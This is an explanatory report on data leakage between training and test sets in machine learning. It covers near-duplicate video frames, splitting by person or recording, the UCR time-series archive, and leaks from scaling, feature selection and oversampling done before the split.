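# Data leakage between training and test sets, and why splitting by identity can miss near-duplicate video frames

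## What is a held-out test set supposed to measure?

A held-out test set is a part of a labelled dataset that developers keep out of a machine-learning model's training and use afterwards to estimate how well the model will do on new cases. The estimate goes wrong when information about the held-out cases reaches the model anyway, which researchers call data leakage. Datasets cut from video are especially prone to it. Neighbouring frames are almost identical but have different file names, so a split that keeps each file name on one side can still put one frame in the training set and its neighbour in the test set.

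The setting throughout is supervised learning, in which a computer builds a rule from examples with known answers. Loog (2017), in *Supervised Classification*, introduces it with the problem of telling apples from oranges. Someone collects a number of fruits, records some measurements of each (its features, $x$; for a photograph these are often just the pixel values) and attaches the correct answer (its label, $y$). A training algorithm then looks for a function $f$ that turns features into labels, so nobody has to write down what botanists know about the two fruits. When the labels are categories, as here, the function is called a classifier. It has to work on fruit that nobody has measured yet, since a lookup table could correctly label the fruit already collected.

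### Training, validation and test sets

A score on the training data is worth little. The *Cross-validation* page in the user guide for scikit-learn, a popular Python library, warns that a model that only repeated stored labels would get a perfect score on that data and could be useless on anything else. Developers therefore hold some examples back for testing. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends.

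Developers usually divide their data into three sets. Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues (2020) describe the purpose of each in *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)*, a set of guidelines by engineers from rail, aerospace and car-parts companies. The training set is used to fix the model's parameters, the internal numbers that the training algorithm adjusts. The validation set is used to check progress and to choose hyperparameters, which are settings such as the size of each adjustment. The test set is used last, and Cappi and colleagues want it kept secret until then. A separate test set is needed because a developer who tries fifty settings and keeps the one with the best validation score has picked partly for skill and partly for luck. Only examples that played no part in training or in that choice can show how much of the score was luck.

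When examples are too scarce to divide into three sets, developers usually use cross-validation. They divide the data into $k$ equal parts, or folds (five or ten are common), train a model on all folds but one, and score it on the fold left out. They repeat this until every fold has been left out once, then average the $k$ scores. The model that goes into use need not be any of these $k$ models, so it is less clear what the average measures. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved for ordinary linear regression that cross-validation estimates the average error over many possible training sets from the same population better than it estimates the error of the particular model at hand. Cross-validation also typically overstates the error somewhat, because each of the $k$ models learns from fewer examples than the full dataset holds, as *Introduction to Machine Learning*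 (2024) explains. Leakage usually biases the estimate in the other direction, making a model look better than it is.

### The quantity behind the score

Behind any test score stands a population of interest: the cases about which the score is meant to be informative, such as next year's patients or videos that nobody has filmed yet. Write $P$ for the distribution of feature–label pairs in that population, and $\ell$ for a loss, a number that is larger the worse the prediction. The generalisation error of a trained model $f$ is its expected loss on a new draw from $P$:

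$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big]$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, $R(f)$ is the share of the population that $f$ gets wrong, and accuracy is $1 - R(f)$. Loog calls $R(f)$ the true error rate, and *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls it the risk, noting that some people use "generalization error" for the gap between the loss on training data and the loss on new data. Here "generalization error" always means $R(f)$.

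Nobody can compute $R(f)$, because nobody has all of $P$. What a developer can compute is the average loss over $m$ test items:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell(f(x_j),y_j)$$

This average estimates $R(f)$ if each test item is drawn from $P$ independently of the training data. With the training data held fixed, $f$ is a fixed function, and independence means that knowing the training data doesn't change which test items are likely. Every term in the sum therefore has expected value $R(f)$, and so does the average. DataEval's *Data Leakage*, from the documentation of a dataset-checking tool, also requires independent draws for training and test, and a distribution that matches the one the model will encounter in use.

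If the test items are not independent of the training data, the argument fails at its middle step, because the test items no longer follow $P$ given the training data. They cluster around the items to which the algorithm fitted $f$, so the average estimates the loss on cases that resemble the training data more closely than the population does. A larger test set of the same kind makes this estimate more precise but does not remove its bias.

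The argument above requires that the training items give no information about a particular test item beyond what they give about the population. A training frame taken a thirtieth of a second before a test frame breaks this condition. Cappi and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which two datasets are independent only if observing one gives no way to predict the other. Taken literally, that would rule out even a thousand photographs of other apples, since they help predict what the next apple will look like.

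Independence among the test items is a separate matter, and it affects how far the average may differ from $R(f)$ by chance. Cappi and colleagues give a bound for independent draws. Under that bound, if a model gets 5% of 1,000 test items wrong, its true error rate is below about 7.3% with 95% confidence. The bound does not apply if the 1,000 items are frames from ten videos, even if none of those videos was used in training.

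All of this depends on what $P$ is, which the dataset alone cannot determine. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) discusses the medical cases. If doctors will use a model to diagnose new patients, the training and test sets must contain different people. If the model will forecast the future state of patients it already has data on, the same person may appear in both sets, with earlier records in training and later ones in the test. If the model will be used at other hospitals, the test data must come from hospitals that are not in the training set.

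Varga (2026), in *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation*, describes a mismatch of this kind. The system under review recognises rescue gestures from a drone's camera, and its developers reported accuracy above 99% after a random 90/10 split of data from six people. If the six contributed about equally, each accounts for a sixth of the data, so a test set of one tenth is too small to hold all of any one person's data, and everyone in it also appears in training. A rescue drone has to recognise gestures from people who were not in its training data, and the reported accuracy is no evidence of how well the system would do that. Varga did not test it on new people either.

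### Memorising

The nearest-neighbour classifier is the simplest model that shows how a test score can fail. Its training consists of little more than storing every training example. To label a new item, it finds the stored example with the closest features and copies that example's label. It makes no errors on its own training set because, as lecture notes from Duke University explain, every point is closest to itself. This is pure memorisation, so the classifier would still make no errors on that set if the labels had been assigned by coin toss.

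A classifier can memorise its whole training set and still generalise. *Overfitting or perfect fitting* (2018) restates a classical result about the nearest-neighbour rule, which stores every training example. With enough data, the rule's error on new cases is at most twice the lowest error that any classifier could reach. But a training score cannot show whether a model generalises, and a test score can show this only if the test items have no near-copies in the training set.

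Suppose someone labels each of a hundred videos by coin toss, then randomly splits their frames between training and test sets. If the closest training frame to each test frame comes from the same video, a nearest-neighbour classifier will score 100% on the test set. It can't be expected to beat 50% on a new video, because the labels are unrelated to what the videos show.

Saeb and colleagues construct a similar case in which a classifier must infer Parkinson's disease from walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, two people with the disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2, and each contributes ten identical records. With a random split by record, the training set nearly always includes records from the same person as each test record, and accuracy is 100%. When all of a person's records are kept out of training, Saeb and colleagues put accuracy at roughly 50%, since the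 slow healthy walker and the fast patient do not fit the general pattern. A nearest-neighbour classifier would get all four people wrong, because when each is left out in turn, the closest remaining speed belongs to someone with the opposite diagnosis.

The nearest-neighbour rule shows how misleading a test score can be in the worst case. Neural networks do not look up the closest example, and how much they memorise varies.

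### Keys, hashes and embeddings

To keep related items on one side of a split, software compares their labels for equality. Any label used this way is an identity key. An item key, such as a file name, identifies one stored item. A source key identifies where items came from, such as a person, animal, recording or place.

Source keys depend on how people gathered the data. *TAO* (2020) describes an object-tracking dataset drawn from several older video collections and lists a different key for nearly every one: the uploader for YouTube and Flickr videos, the driving sequence for footage from cars with several cameras, and the film for shots cut from films. Keys can also nest. In imaging of the heart's arteries, a patient may have several recordings, a recording several lesions, and a lesion many frames. *Review and recommendations for using artificial intelligence in intracoronary optical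 coherence tomography* (2025) found no agreement on which level to split by: of 39 papers, 16 split by patient, 3 by recording, 11 by lesion and 7 by single frame.

A content hash is a short code that software computes from a file's bytes or its decoded pixels. Identical data always give the same code, but changing a single pixel in practice produces an unrelated code. Comparing hashes therefore finds exact copies of a picture but misses cropped or recompressed versions.

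A perceptual hash is also a short code computed from an image, but it is designed to give similar images similar codes. Software compares two codes by counting the positions at which they differ.

An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a trained network uses to represent an image. Similar images have embeddings that are close together, so the distance between two embeddings can measure how similar the images are. Which images count as similar depends on the network's training.

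### One dataset, three splits

*A HamNoSys-Guided Dataset and Baselines for Fine-Grained Isolated Handshape Recognition* (Sarkar, Patra and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 15 people forming each of 160 handshapes from a notation system for sign languages. Each person held each shape for one ten-second clip while slowly rotating the hand. Keeping every fifth frame left 60 images per clip and 144,000 in all. Each image's path identifies the person, video and frame. For example, in `s0001/.../v0000014_frame_00000.png`, `s0001` is the person, `v0000014` is the video and `frame_00000` is the frame.

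When the dataset is split by image, with 70% of the images in training, about 42 frames of a typical clip go into training and the other 18 go into validation and test. The score then estimates how well a model can label the remaining frames of a clip when most of them already have labels. Someone may want to know this, for instance to save annotators work. The image-recognition network ViT-B/16 reached 86.2% on this split.

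A split by video would keep all 60 frames of a clip together, so the score would measure performance on new recordings of people who also appear in the training set. Because each person made only one clip of each handshape, the training set would show the person in a test clip forming other handshapes, and other people forming the same handshape, but never that person forming that handshape. Testing how a model handles a known signer repeating a known handshape on another day would require a second round of filming. Sarkar and colleagues did not run a split by video.

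Sarkar and colleagues also split the data by person, leaving out each of the 15 in turn, to estimate performance on people the model has no images of. ViT-B/16 fell to 45.2%, 41 points below its result on the split by image. The split by person left about 110,000 images for training, compared with 97,370 in the split by image, so a shortage of training images does not explain the drop. The two splits differ both in near-duplicate frames and in whether the hands are unfamiliar, and without a split by video we can't tell how much each difference contributed. Sarkar and colleagues offer the higher figure only as a reference for people already in the training data.

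The drop can be smaller. In *A View Independent Classification Framework for Yoga Postures* (2022), which used data from 51 people, a classifier scored 99.7% when the data was split by frame and one or two percentage points less when it was split by person.

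## What counts as leakage, and what does not?

Practitioners often use "leakage" to mean overlap. *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026) reports interviews with ten people who work on vision systems for cars, who essentially defined leakage as having the same or very similar data in the training and evaluation sets. That definition covers neighbouring video frames, but it doesn't establish how similar is too similar. One answer included images with the same view, the same weather or the same time of recording. By that standard, one rainy street in the training set would make every rainy street in the test set count as leakage, even though a car has to handle rain that looks like the rain in its training data.

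Researchers usually define leakage in terms of information. In *Leakage in data mining*, Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues (2012) define it as introducing "information about the data mining target that should not be legitimately available". The target is the label the model has to predict. To settle what is legitimate, they ask developers to define the model's goal explicitly, which in practice means stating what it will predict and what people will know when it makes the prediction. Their safeguard is a "learn-predict separation", under which a model may learn only from information that would be legitimately available when it predicts the cases on which it is scored.

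This definition covers errors that involve no overlap between training and test sets, which a search for copies would miss. *Don't Push the Button!* (Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete, 2024) describes a medical data-mining competition in which each record included the patient's identification number. The number helped to predict which patients had malignant findings, perhaps because it reflected where they lived. Whether using the number counts as leakage depends on the model's purpose. Keeping it could be defensible if the model is meant to take location into account, but not if it is meant to make predictions from the patient's own condition.

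Kapoor and Narayanan's *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023) defines leakage as "a spurious relationship between the independent variables and the target variable" that arises from data collection, sampling or pre-processing. The relationship is spurious because it does not hold in the population the scientific claim is about. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical and applied researchers, adds that information about the test items can leak even if their labels stay hidden.

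These definitions agree on most cases but differ on borderline ones. In the rest of this report, leakage means that training or model selection uses information that would not be available in the situation the test is meant to represent, so the score no longer supports the claim people base on it.

### Eight types of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage errors into three types. In L1, developers fail to separate training and test data cleanly. In L2, the model uses features it should not have. In L3, the test set does not come from the population the claim is about.

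| Code | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L1.1 | No test set | A developer reports the model's score on its own training data. |
| L1.2 | Pre-processing on training and test data together | A developer fills gaps in the records with averages over the whole dataset, then splits it. |
| L1.3 | Feature selection on training and test data together | A developer keeps the ten blood markers that best separate sick from healthy people in the whole dataset, then splits it. |
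| L1.4 | Duplicates | The same photograph is in both sets under two file names. |
| L2 | Illegitimate features | A model predicts high blood pressure from records that list drugs against high blood pressure. |
| L3.1 | Temporal leakage | A developer trains a forecasting model on data from 2024 and tests it on data from 2022. |
| L3.2 | Non-independence | Tissue images of one patient are in both sets, although the claim concerns new patients. |
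| L3.3 | Sampling bias | A test set for diagnosing autism omits the borderline cases, although the claim covers everyone. |

The examples about blood-pressure drugs, tissue images and autism come from published studies that Kapoor and Narayanan cite. DataEval describes another case of illegitimate features in images, frames from a targeting system with cross-hairs and range readings drawn over the scene. Those marks tend to appear once an operator has already found a target, so a model can learn to detect the marks instead of the target, and it will then fail on footage without them.

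Kapoor and Narayanan counted papers affected by leakage, using reviews in which researchers had criticised work in their own fields. Their 2022 preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, counts 329 papers in 17 fields, from 20 reviews. The 2023 journal version counts 294, also in 17 fields, from 22 reviews, and its total is the one to cite. Most of the drop probably comes from stricter counting. The preprint marks all 62 papers in a radiology review and all 30 in a computer-security review as affected, whereas the pair's running list, on a Princeton University web page with the same title, gives 16 and 22. By May 2024 that list had reached 648 papers in 30 fields.

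These totals don't measure how common leakage is. Kapoor and Narayanan present theirs as a lower bound and did not sample papers systematically, and most of the reviewers read only the papers, without checking code or data. The totals also don't measure how many findings were wrong. DataEval describes the 329 as papers whose findings failed once someone corrected the leakage, but a survey of reported errors can't establish that. Kapoor and Narayanan did correct the errors in one field, civil war prediction. They found errors in four of the twelve papers with complete code and data, and these were the only four that reported complex models beating logistic regression, a much older statistical method. After correction, the advantage disappeared in three and almost disappeared in the fourth.

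### Where neighbouring frames belong

Consecutive video frames fall under both duplicates (L1.4) and non-independence (L3.2). Kapoor and Narayanan describe duplicates as the same data in both the training and test sets, which strictly excludes consecutive frames because their pixels differ. DataEval extends the type to near-identical variants, such as crops, recompressed copies and images with altered brightness, so it includes the frames. The frames are also non-independent because they come from one recording, and DataEval lists a burst of video as an example of a shared unit. DataEval treats duplicates and non-independence as one phenomenon, seen either in single items or in the units they come from.

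The two types do not always occur together. Frames filmed ten minutes apart from a moving car may look nothing alike and still share a camera, a driver and a street. Two tourists who photograph a monument from the same spot produce near-duplicates without sharing a camera or a recording. In *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025) call it hard leakage when identical images occur in both sets and soft leakage when the images are nearly identical, as neighbouring frames are.

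Whether neighbouring frames are classed as duplicates or as non-independent samples matters because Kapoor and Narayanan make an exception for non-independence but not for duplicates. They write that dependence between training and test samples is leakage unless the claim is about a distribution with "the same dependence structure". This exception ought to cover duplicates too. A spam filter, for example, receives the same message thousands of times. If someone removed from its test set every message that also occurs in training, the score would understate how much spam the filter stops. The rule for non-independence is therefore the best one for judging neighbouring frames, however a developer finds them.

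### One split, several claims

If that is right, nobody can tell from a split alone whether it leaks. Sarkar and colleagues' random split of handshape images is fair for a claim about the remaining frames of partly labelled clips, but it leaks if the claim is about new signers. *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026), an audit of models that predict how very small drones move, takes the same position. It tests whether access to the same recording changes scores when the stated aim is to predict a new flight, and it does not reject every random split of flight data.

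Developers sometimes use this reasoning to defend their own splits. *A wearable electrical hemodynamic imaging ring* (2026) concerns blood-pressure monitoring without a cuff, and every person in it contributes data to both the training and the test set. The paper defends this split by saying that researchers in the field currently take leakage to mean test samples appearing in the training set, which did not happen. It also grants that whether a split leaks depends on what the developers claim about generalisation. Only the second argument can justify the split. However the field defines leakage, the score from this split doesn't show how well the ring will work on people whose data were never in training. The developers also trained the models with each person's data entirely in either the training or the test set, and reported those results separately.

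Apicella and colleagues discuss an extreme case, transductive learning, in which a model only has to label a fixed collection of items that is already at hand. Since nobody will apply the model to anything else, a developer may use the features of all the items, but not the hidden labels. Their example is a library that wants to fill in missing genres for its books. Each book's record includes a shelf code, and mystery novels always stand on the mystery shelves. They count the code as leakage, which seems doubtful. If the unlabelled books already stand on those shelves, the code is legitimately available, and the library could read the genre off it without any model.

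Because leakage depends on the claim being made, a developer can defend any split by narrowing the claim, but the narrower claim is usually less interesting. The gesture-recognition score that Varga criticised would be acceptable as a claim about the six people in the dataset, but that claim would be useless to a rescue service. The usual problem is that developers publish a score without saying what it is meant to show, and readers assume a broad claim.

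*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), a study of 2,047 datasets, uses the term "boundary leakage" for a split that does not match the boundary a model must cross in use, such as the step to a later period, a new group or a new place. The score from ordinary cross-validation with random folds cannot reveal this mismatch, because random mixing destroys the structure that would show it. Developers have to decide what they want to claim about the model first, and then choose a split that tests that claim.

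### The UCR archive

Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026), in *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, examined the whole UCR archive in this way. Researchers routinely compare classifiers on this benchmark of 128 time series datasets, which mostly contain sequences of measurements such as heartbeats or household power use. For each dataset, Swelam and colleagues worked out what would count as a new case in practice (a new patient, say, or a new recording of a familiar person) and whether the dataset's fixed split keeps such cases apart. AI agents traced the sources and checked one another's drafts, and the researchers decided the cases where the agents' verdicts conflicted or were low-confidence.

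Swelam and colleagues found leakage in 41 of the 128 datasets: 17 have duplicates across the split, and 24 have shared sources without exact copies. They could confirm that the training and test sets had separate sources in only 7. For 65 datasets, the records contain too little information about who or what produced each series, so 41 is a lower bound. Of the remaining 15, computer programs generated 8, and 7 consist of different days or windows from one continuing process, which the researchers did not count as leakage.

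To find duplicates, Swelam and colleagues hashed each series' values and looked for matches between the training and test sets. They then scored MiniRocket, a widely used time-series classifier, separately on test series with an identical copy in the training set and on those without one.

| Dataset | Test series with a copy in training | Accuracy on those | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
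| PowerCons | 37.2% | 100% | 99.1% |
| Crop | 16.4% | 99.2% | 72.2% |
| Worms | 13.0% | 100% | 70.1% |
| ElectricDevices | 2.7% | 36.5% | 75.2% |
| InlineSkate | 1.1% | 100% | 47.1% |

A dataset can contain many copies without inflating accuracy much. PowerCons has the largest share of copies in the archive, but the task is so easy that they add only about a third of a percentage point to overall accuracy. In Crop, copies raise overall accuracy from 72.2% to about 76.6%. These differences are only a rough guide, since the copied series may have been easier to classify anyway. Swelam and colleagues also retrained MiniRocket after removing the duplicates, and accuracy fell on several datasets.

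In ElectricDevices, the copies lower the score because some identical series have different labels, so no classifier can get them all right. Most of these series record an appliance that was either on or off during the day. Two households can easily produce the same record, so a match doesn't necessarily mean that the same household is in both sets. A deployed model would probably also be given series that match its training data by coincidence.

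Swelam and colleagues apply opposite rules to data from the same subject, depending on the task. If a model has to recognise a class in new subjects, all data from one subject must stay on one side of the split. If it has to recognise a known subject, that subject must be in the training set, and the test set must contain new recordings of the same subject. Keeping each subject on one side would make the second task impossible, because the model would have no labels for the subjects in the test set.

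Two of the datasets come from the same muscle signals, recorded while five people performed six kinds of grasp. In the first, the task is to identify the grasp. Its split puts grasps by all five people in both the training and test sets, so it cannot show how a model would do on a sixth person. In the second, the task is to identify the person. All five people should be in both sets for this task, but each person sat for only one session, and the split shuffles the repetitions from that session. A model could recognise the placement of the electrodes along with the person. The pig recordings have the same problem. Researchers made them to study bleeding, and the archive uses them for the task of identifying which of 52 pigs produced a trace. The training set holds the first parts of each pig's recordings, and the test set holds later parts of the same recordings.

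The archive also offers one gesture dataset with both kinds of split. In GesturePebbleZ1, the training data come from the first session in which four people wore a watch, and the test data come from the second. GesturePebbleZ2 uses two of the people for training and the other two for testing. Swelam and colleagues flag GesturePebbleZ1 and clear GesturePebbleZ2 because they consider new wearers the relevant case. For a watch that its owner trains before use, GesturePebbleZ1 would be the better test. Some of the 24 verdicts on shared sources therefore depend on the researchers' view of what a dataset is for, which they mark as inference in their records. The 17 duplicate findings establish that copies exist without such a judgement, but deciding how much the copies matter requires one.

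Series can also share a source without being copies of each other. The Wafer dataset contains six sensor traces for each silicon wafer in a chip factory, stored as six separate cases. For every training case, the test set contains another sensor's trace from the same wafer, and 99 of the 104 production runs appear in both sets.

The Yoga dataset comes closest to the problem of video frames. A classifier has to tell two actors apart by their outlines, taken from video. No test frame is identical to a training frame, so a search for exact duplicates finds nothing. But every training frame has a near-duplicate in the test set, at a median distance of 2.09, compared with 23.8 between random pairs. Splitting by person could not fix this, because the task is to recognise these two actors. Only footage from another occasion could show whether a model recognises the actors or relies on the filming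 conditions.

### Borderline cases

DataEval does not count a hard task or a small training set as leakage, because in neither case does information cross a boundary it should not. If an X-ray does not show whether a patient is ill, the model's test score will be low, and that score will be accurate. Both conditions can still complicate a search for leakage. If the score drops when a developer splits the data differently, part of the drop may come from a smaller or less varied training set.

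Researchers disagree about whether a biased sample counts as leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan include it as L3.3, though they acknowledge that earlier work did not. They include it because, like the other types, it arises from a spurious correlation and inflates the score. Apicella and colleagues object that it biases the evaluation without leaking information into training. They are right under the definition adopted above. In the autism example, the test set could be independent of the training data, and the score could be accurate for clear-cut cases. The error is in applying that score to everyone. The remedies also differ, because a developer can often fix leakage between frames by splitting the same data differently, but a new split cannot add the borderline patients missing from the dataset.

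Repeated use of one test set is harder to classify, because it can push the best model's score above its true accuracy even when no test item has entered training. Suppose a team scores fifty models on the same 1,000 test items and keeps the best, and that all fifty guess independently between two equally common labels. Each model's true accuracy is 50%, but the scores vary with a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points, so the best of the fifty will on average reach about 53.6%. With a thousand such models, the average best would be about 55.1%.

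Apicella and colleagues treat choosing models by their test scores as another evaluation bias, the multiple-comparisons problem, because nothing passes from the test data to the training stage. DataEval counts it as leakage because each score that guides the choice of the next model brings a little test information into development. DataEval's view is better when model selection is part of development, because a team that picks a setting by its test score has fitted that setting to the test set, even if an algorithm fitted everything else to the training set.

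Inspecting the dataset cannot reveal whether the test set has influenced choices about the model, because the items themselves are unchanged. *Model validation in machine learning* calls this process "test-set erosion" and describes its symptom as a test score that rises from version to version without a matching gain on independent data. The guide recommends making decisions in advance and getting a new test set once the old one has influenced any choice.

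Researchers disagree about how much such reuse has distorted well-known benchmarks. In 2019 Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar built a new test set for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by following the original procedure. Existing models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* attributes the drop to years of reuse, while DataEval cites it as an example of sampling bias. Recht and colleagues concluded that reuse was not the cause and attributed the drop to slightly harder images. Models that scored higher on the old test set also scored higher on the new one, by an even wider margin, which would be surprising if their lead had come from fitting the old images.

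Overlap between training and test data is not leakage if the same overlap will occur in use, but the test has to match its amount and timing. The random split of the handshape images puts most frames of a typical clip in training. If annotators plan to label only three of a clip's 60 frames and leave the rest to the model, there will be far less overlap than in the test, and the test score will probably be too high for their purpose. ECG200, a heartbeat dataset in the UCR archive, has a problem with timing. All 200 beats come from one recording of one patient. A monitor built for that patient would be used on later recordings of the same heart, but the dataset has no second recording to test it on.

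## How do pre-processing steps carry test information into training?

Before training a model, developers usually rescale measurements, fill gaps, discard features, cut long recordings into pieces or create extra examples of rare cases. Any of these steps can leak test information into training if developers apply it to the whole dataset before splitting it. Scaling, gap-filling and feature selection compute something from the data, such as an average or a list of useful features, and if the computation includes test items, the processed training data depend on them. Augmentation, oversampling and cutting turn one item into several related ones, which a random split then spreads across the training and test sets.

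### Fitting a step to all the data

The simplest case is standardisation, which puts features measured in different units on a common scale. It replaces each value $x$ of a feature with

$$T(x) = \frac{x - \hat\mu}{\hat\sigma}$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the feature's mean and $\hat\sigma$ its standard deviation. The leak depends on which items the developer uses to compute them. With $n$ training items and $m$ test items, the mean over the whole dataset is

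$$\hat\mu = \hat\mu_{\text{train}} + \frac{m}{n+m}\,\big(\hat\mu_{\text{test}} - \hat\mu_{\text{train}}\big)$$

Normalizing with a mean taken over the whole dataset carries test information into training, because that mean differs from the training mean by the gap between the test and training averages, multiplied by the test set's share of the data. The standard deviation shifts in a similar way. No test labels enter training, and the change in the mean shifts every item by the same amount.

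Suppose a dataset holds the heights of 1,000 people, with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and 200 of them form the test set. The averages of the training and test sets typically differ by about 0.8 cm, so including the test set moves the mean by about 0.16 cm, less than 2% of a standard deviation. With eight people for training and two for testing, the typical shift is ten times as large. Decision trees and ordinary linear regression with an intercept make the same predictions whichever constants the developer subtracts and divides by to scale the data, but methods that compare distances or penalise large coefficients do depend on the scale.

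More data shrinks the shift only if both sets come from the same population. If all the test scans come from a second hospital with a brighter scanner, the training and test averages will differ however many scans there are. Computing the scaling from both hospitals' scans then adapts the training data to the second scanner, even though the developers may be claiming that the model was trained without any data from it.

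Filling in missing values with column averages leaks test information in the same way as scaling. Principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces many features with the few weighted combinations of them that vary most across the data, can leak more. When there are few items and thousands of features, one unusual test item can pull a component towards itself.

*The Elements of Statistical Learning* (2009), a standard textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, permits pre-processing before cross-validation if it ignores the labels, such as keeping the 1,000 most variable of 5,000 features. Moscovich and Rosset (2019) quote this advice in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* and show that such steps can bias the score substantially in either direction.

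In one of Moscovich and Rosset's examples, a model has to predict a number from a category alone. Each category has its own true value, and these values vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The developer first merges all categories that occur only once into a "rare" group, for which the model always predicts zero. If the developer counts categories over the training and held-out items together, the held-out item adds one to the count of its own category, so a single matching training item keeps that category out of the rare group. A new item is not counted, so its category must already occur at least twice. With 20 equally common categories, 20 training items, one held-out item and noise-free measurements, their formulas give a mean squared error of about 0.36 for the held-out item and 0.72 for new items, so the test shows about half the model's real error.

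Keeping the most variable features had the opposite effect in their simulations. A feature may be selected because a held-out item has an extreme value on it, and that value magnifies any error in the feature's coefficient. The held-out error was therefore higher than the true error. In some runs it was so high that a developer would have rejected the model in favour of always predicting zero, although the model did better on new data.

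In all of Moscovich and Rosset's realistic examples, the bias fades as the number of items grows and the number of features stays fixed. If the number of features grows instead and the number of items stays fixed, the bias from a variance filter can grow without limit. They also read 20 *Science* articles that used cross-validation and found that in seven, the researchers had first processed the whole dataset without using the labels. It is unknown whether this changed any of the seven results. The effect of early scaling is probably negligible for a large image collection, but researchers with 60 patients and 20,000 gene measurements can't assume that it is.

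### Selecting features with the test labels

Feature selection usually does far more damage because it tends to use the labels. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman demonstrate this with an artificial dataset of 50 cases, split equally between two classes. Each case has 5,000 features, all random noise, so every classifier has a true error rate of 50%. The blog post *wrong cv* (2019) reproduces the passage and adds code to rerun the experiment.

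The faulty analysis computes each feature's correlation with the label over all 50 cases, keeps the 100 most strongly correlated features, and only then cross-validates a nearest-neighbour classifier on those 100. Over 50 simulations, the average error was 3%.

With 50 cases, the correlation between a noise feature and the label varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.14. Among 5,000 such features, the top 100 therefore have correlations of roughly 0.3 or more. Each predicts the label only weakly, but together they separate the two classes almost perfectly. They also separate the held-out cases, even though those cases are left out of the next step, because the features were chosen using their labels.

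Choosing the 100 features again in each round of cross-validation, using only the training folds, prevents this leak. The chosen features still correlate with the label in those folds, but not in the fold left out. In the blog's experiment, this raised the error to about 53%, a difference from the true 50% that chance could explain. Selecting the features before cross-validation had given an error of 1.8% when the code ranked them by the size of their correlation, whether positive or negative, and 3.3% when it took only the largest positive correlations.

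Real gene data behave similarly. *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation* describes work by Ambroise and McLachlan (2002) on datasets with fewer than 100 samples and 2,000 to 7,000 features. Selecting features first and then leaving out one sample at a time gave error rates very close to zero. The error rates were 15–20% higher on samples kept out of the whole process. In one dataset, the faulty procedure still gave zero error after the researchers scrambled the labels.

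*Measuring the bias of incorrect application of feature selection when using cross-validation* (Demircioğlu, 2021) compared the two orders on ten datasets from radiomics, which computes many numerical features from medical scans. The measure was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Selecting features too early raised the AUC on every dataset, by between 0.02 and 0.15, although for two datasets the difference could have been chance. The inflation tended to be larger where there were fewer patients per feature. On a prostate cancer dataset with 100 patients and 7,105 features, the AUC rose from 0.854 to 1.

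Selecting features before splitting the data can produce a published finding that disappears when someone corrects the order. Apicella and colleagues cite a 2017 study that predicted suicidal thoughts in young people. After correction for leakage in feature selection, its model had no predictive power. The paper had collected 254 citations by the time it was retracted.

*Radiomics in Medical Imaging*, a 2026 review, lists variance filters, PCA and label-based selection as common sources of leakage. All three should be fitted using only the training data, but label-based selection is a much greater concern when judging a finished study.

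### Making several items out of one

A scaling constant computed from the whole dataset lets each test item slightly affect every training item. Oversampling before the split can put most of a test item's content, along with its label, into a single training item, and this effect does not shrink as the dataset grows.

Developers oversample when one class is rare, so that the model does not simply learn to predict the common one. The crudest method repeats items of the rare class. SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Oversampling Technique) creates new ones instead. It takes an item $x_i$ of the rare class, picks another item $x_j$ from among its nearest neighbours in that class, and places a synthetic item at a random point on the line between them:

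$$x_{\text{new}} = x_i + \lambda\,(x_j - x_i), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

The new item gets the label of the rare class. Now suppose the developer splits the data afterwards, and $x_j$ goes into the test set while $x_{\text{new}}$ goes into training. The distance between them is

$$\lVert x_{\text{new}} - x_j \rVert = (1-\lambda)\,\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.9, the training set contains a point that lies nine tenths of the way to the test item and has the correct label. A nearest-neighbour classifier will label the test item correctly unless a healthy person in the training set is closer.

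When SMOTE is applied to 20 ill and 80 healthy people before the split, it has to create 60 synthetic ill patients to balance the classes. Each one lies between two real ill patients, so each real ill patient is an end point for six synthetic ones on average. If four fifths of all items go into training, the training set will contain about five of the six synthetic patients derived from any real ill patient in the test set. The test set is also distorted, since about three quarters of its "ill" cases are synthetic.

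Demircioğlu (2024), in *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics*, compared applying seven resampling methods before the split with applying them inside the training folds, using 15 datasets. When applied before the split, methods that added items inflated the AUC by up to 0.34, while methods that only discarded items of the common class changed it by at most 0.04. On artificial data with random outcomes, SMOTE gave an AUC of about 0.5 when applied inside the training folds and up to 0.90 when applied before the split. The inflation grew with class imbalance, as one would expect, because a rarer class needs more synthetic items.

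Demircioğlu also checked 34 radiomics papers from 2023 and found five whose descriptions strongly suggested this error. An older proof-of-concept study, which oversampled before splitting the data, had reported an AUC of 0.85 for detecting bone metastases that radiologists could not see on CT scans. Demircioğlu estimates the true value at 0.65 to 0.70. This estimate is based on the average relation between class imbalance and AUC inflation in other datasets, so the study would have to be repeated to get a corrected result.

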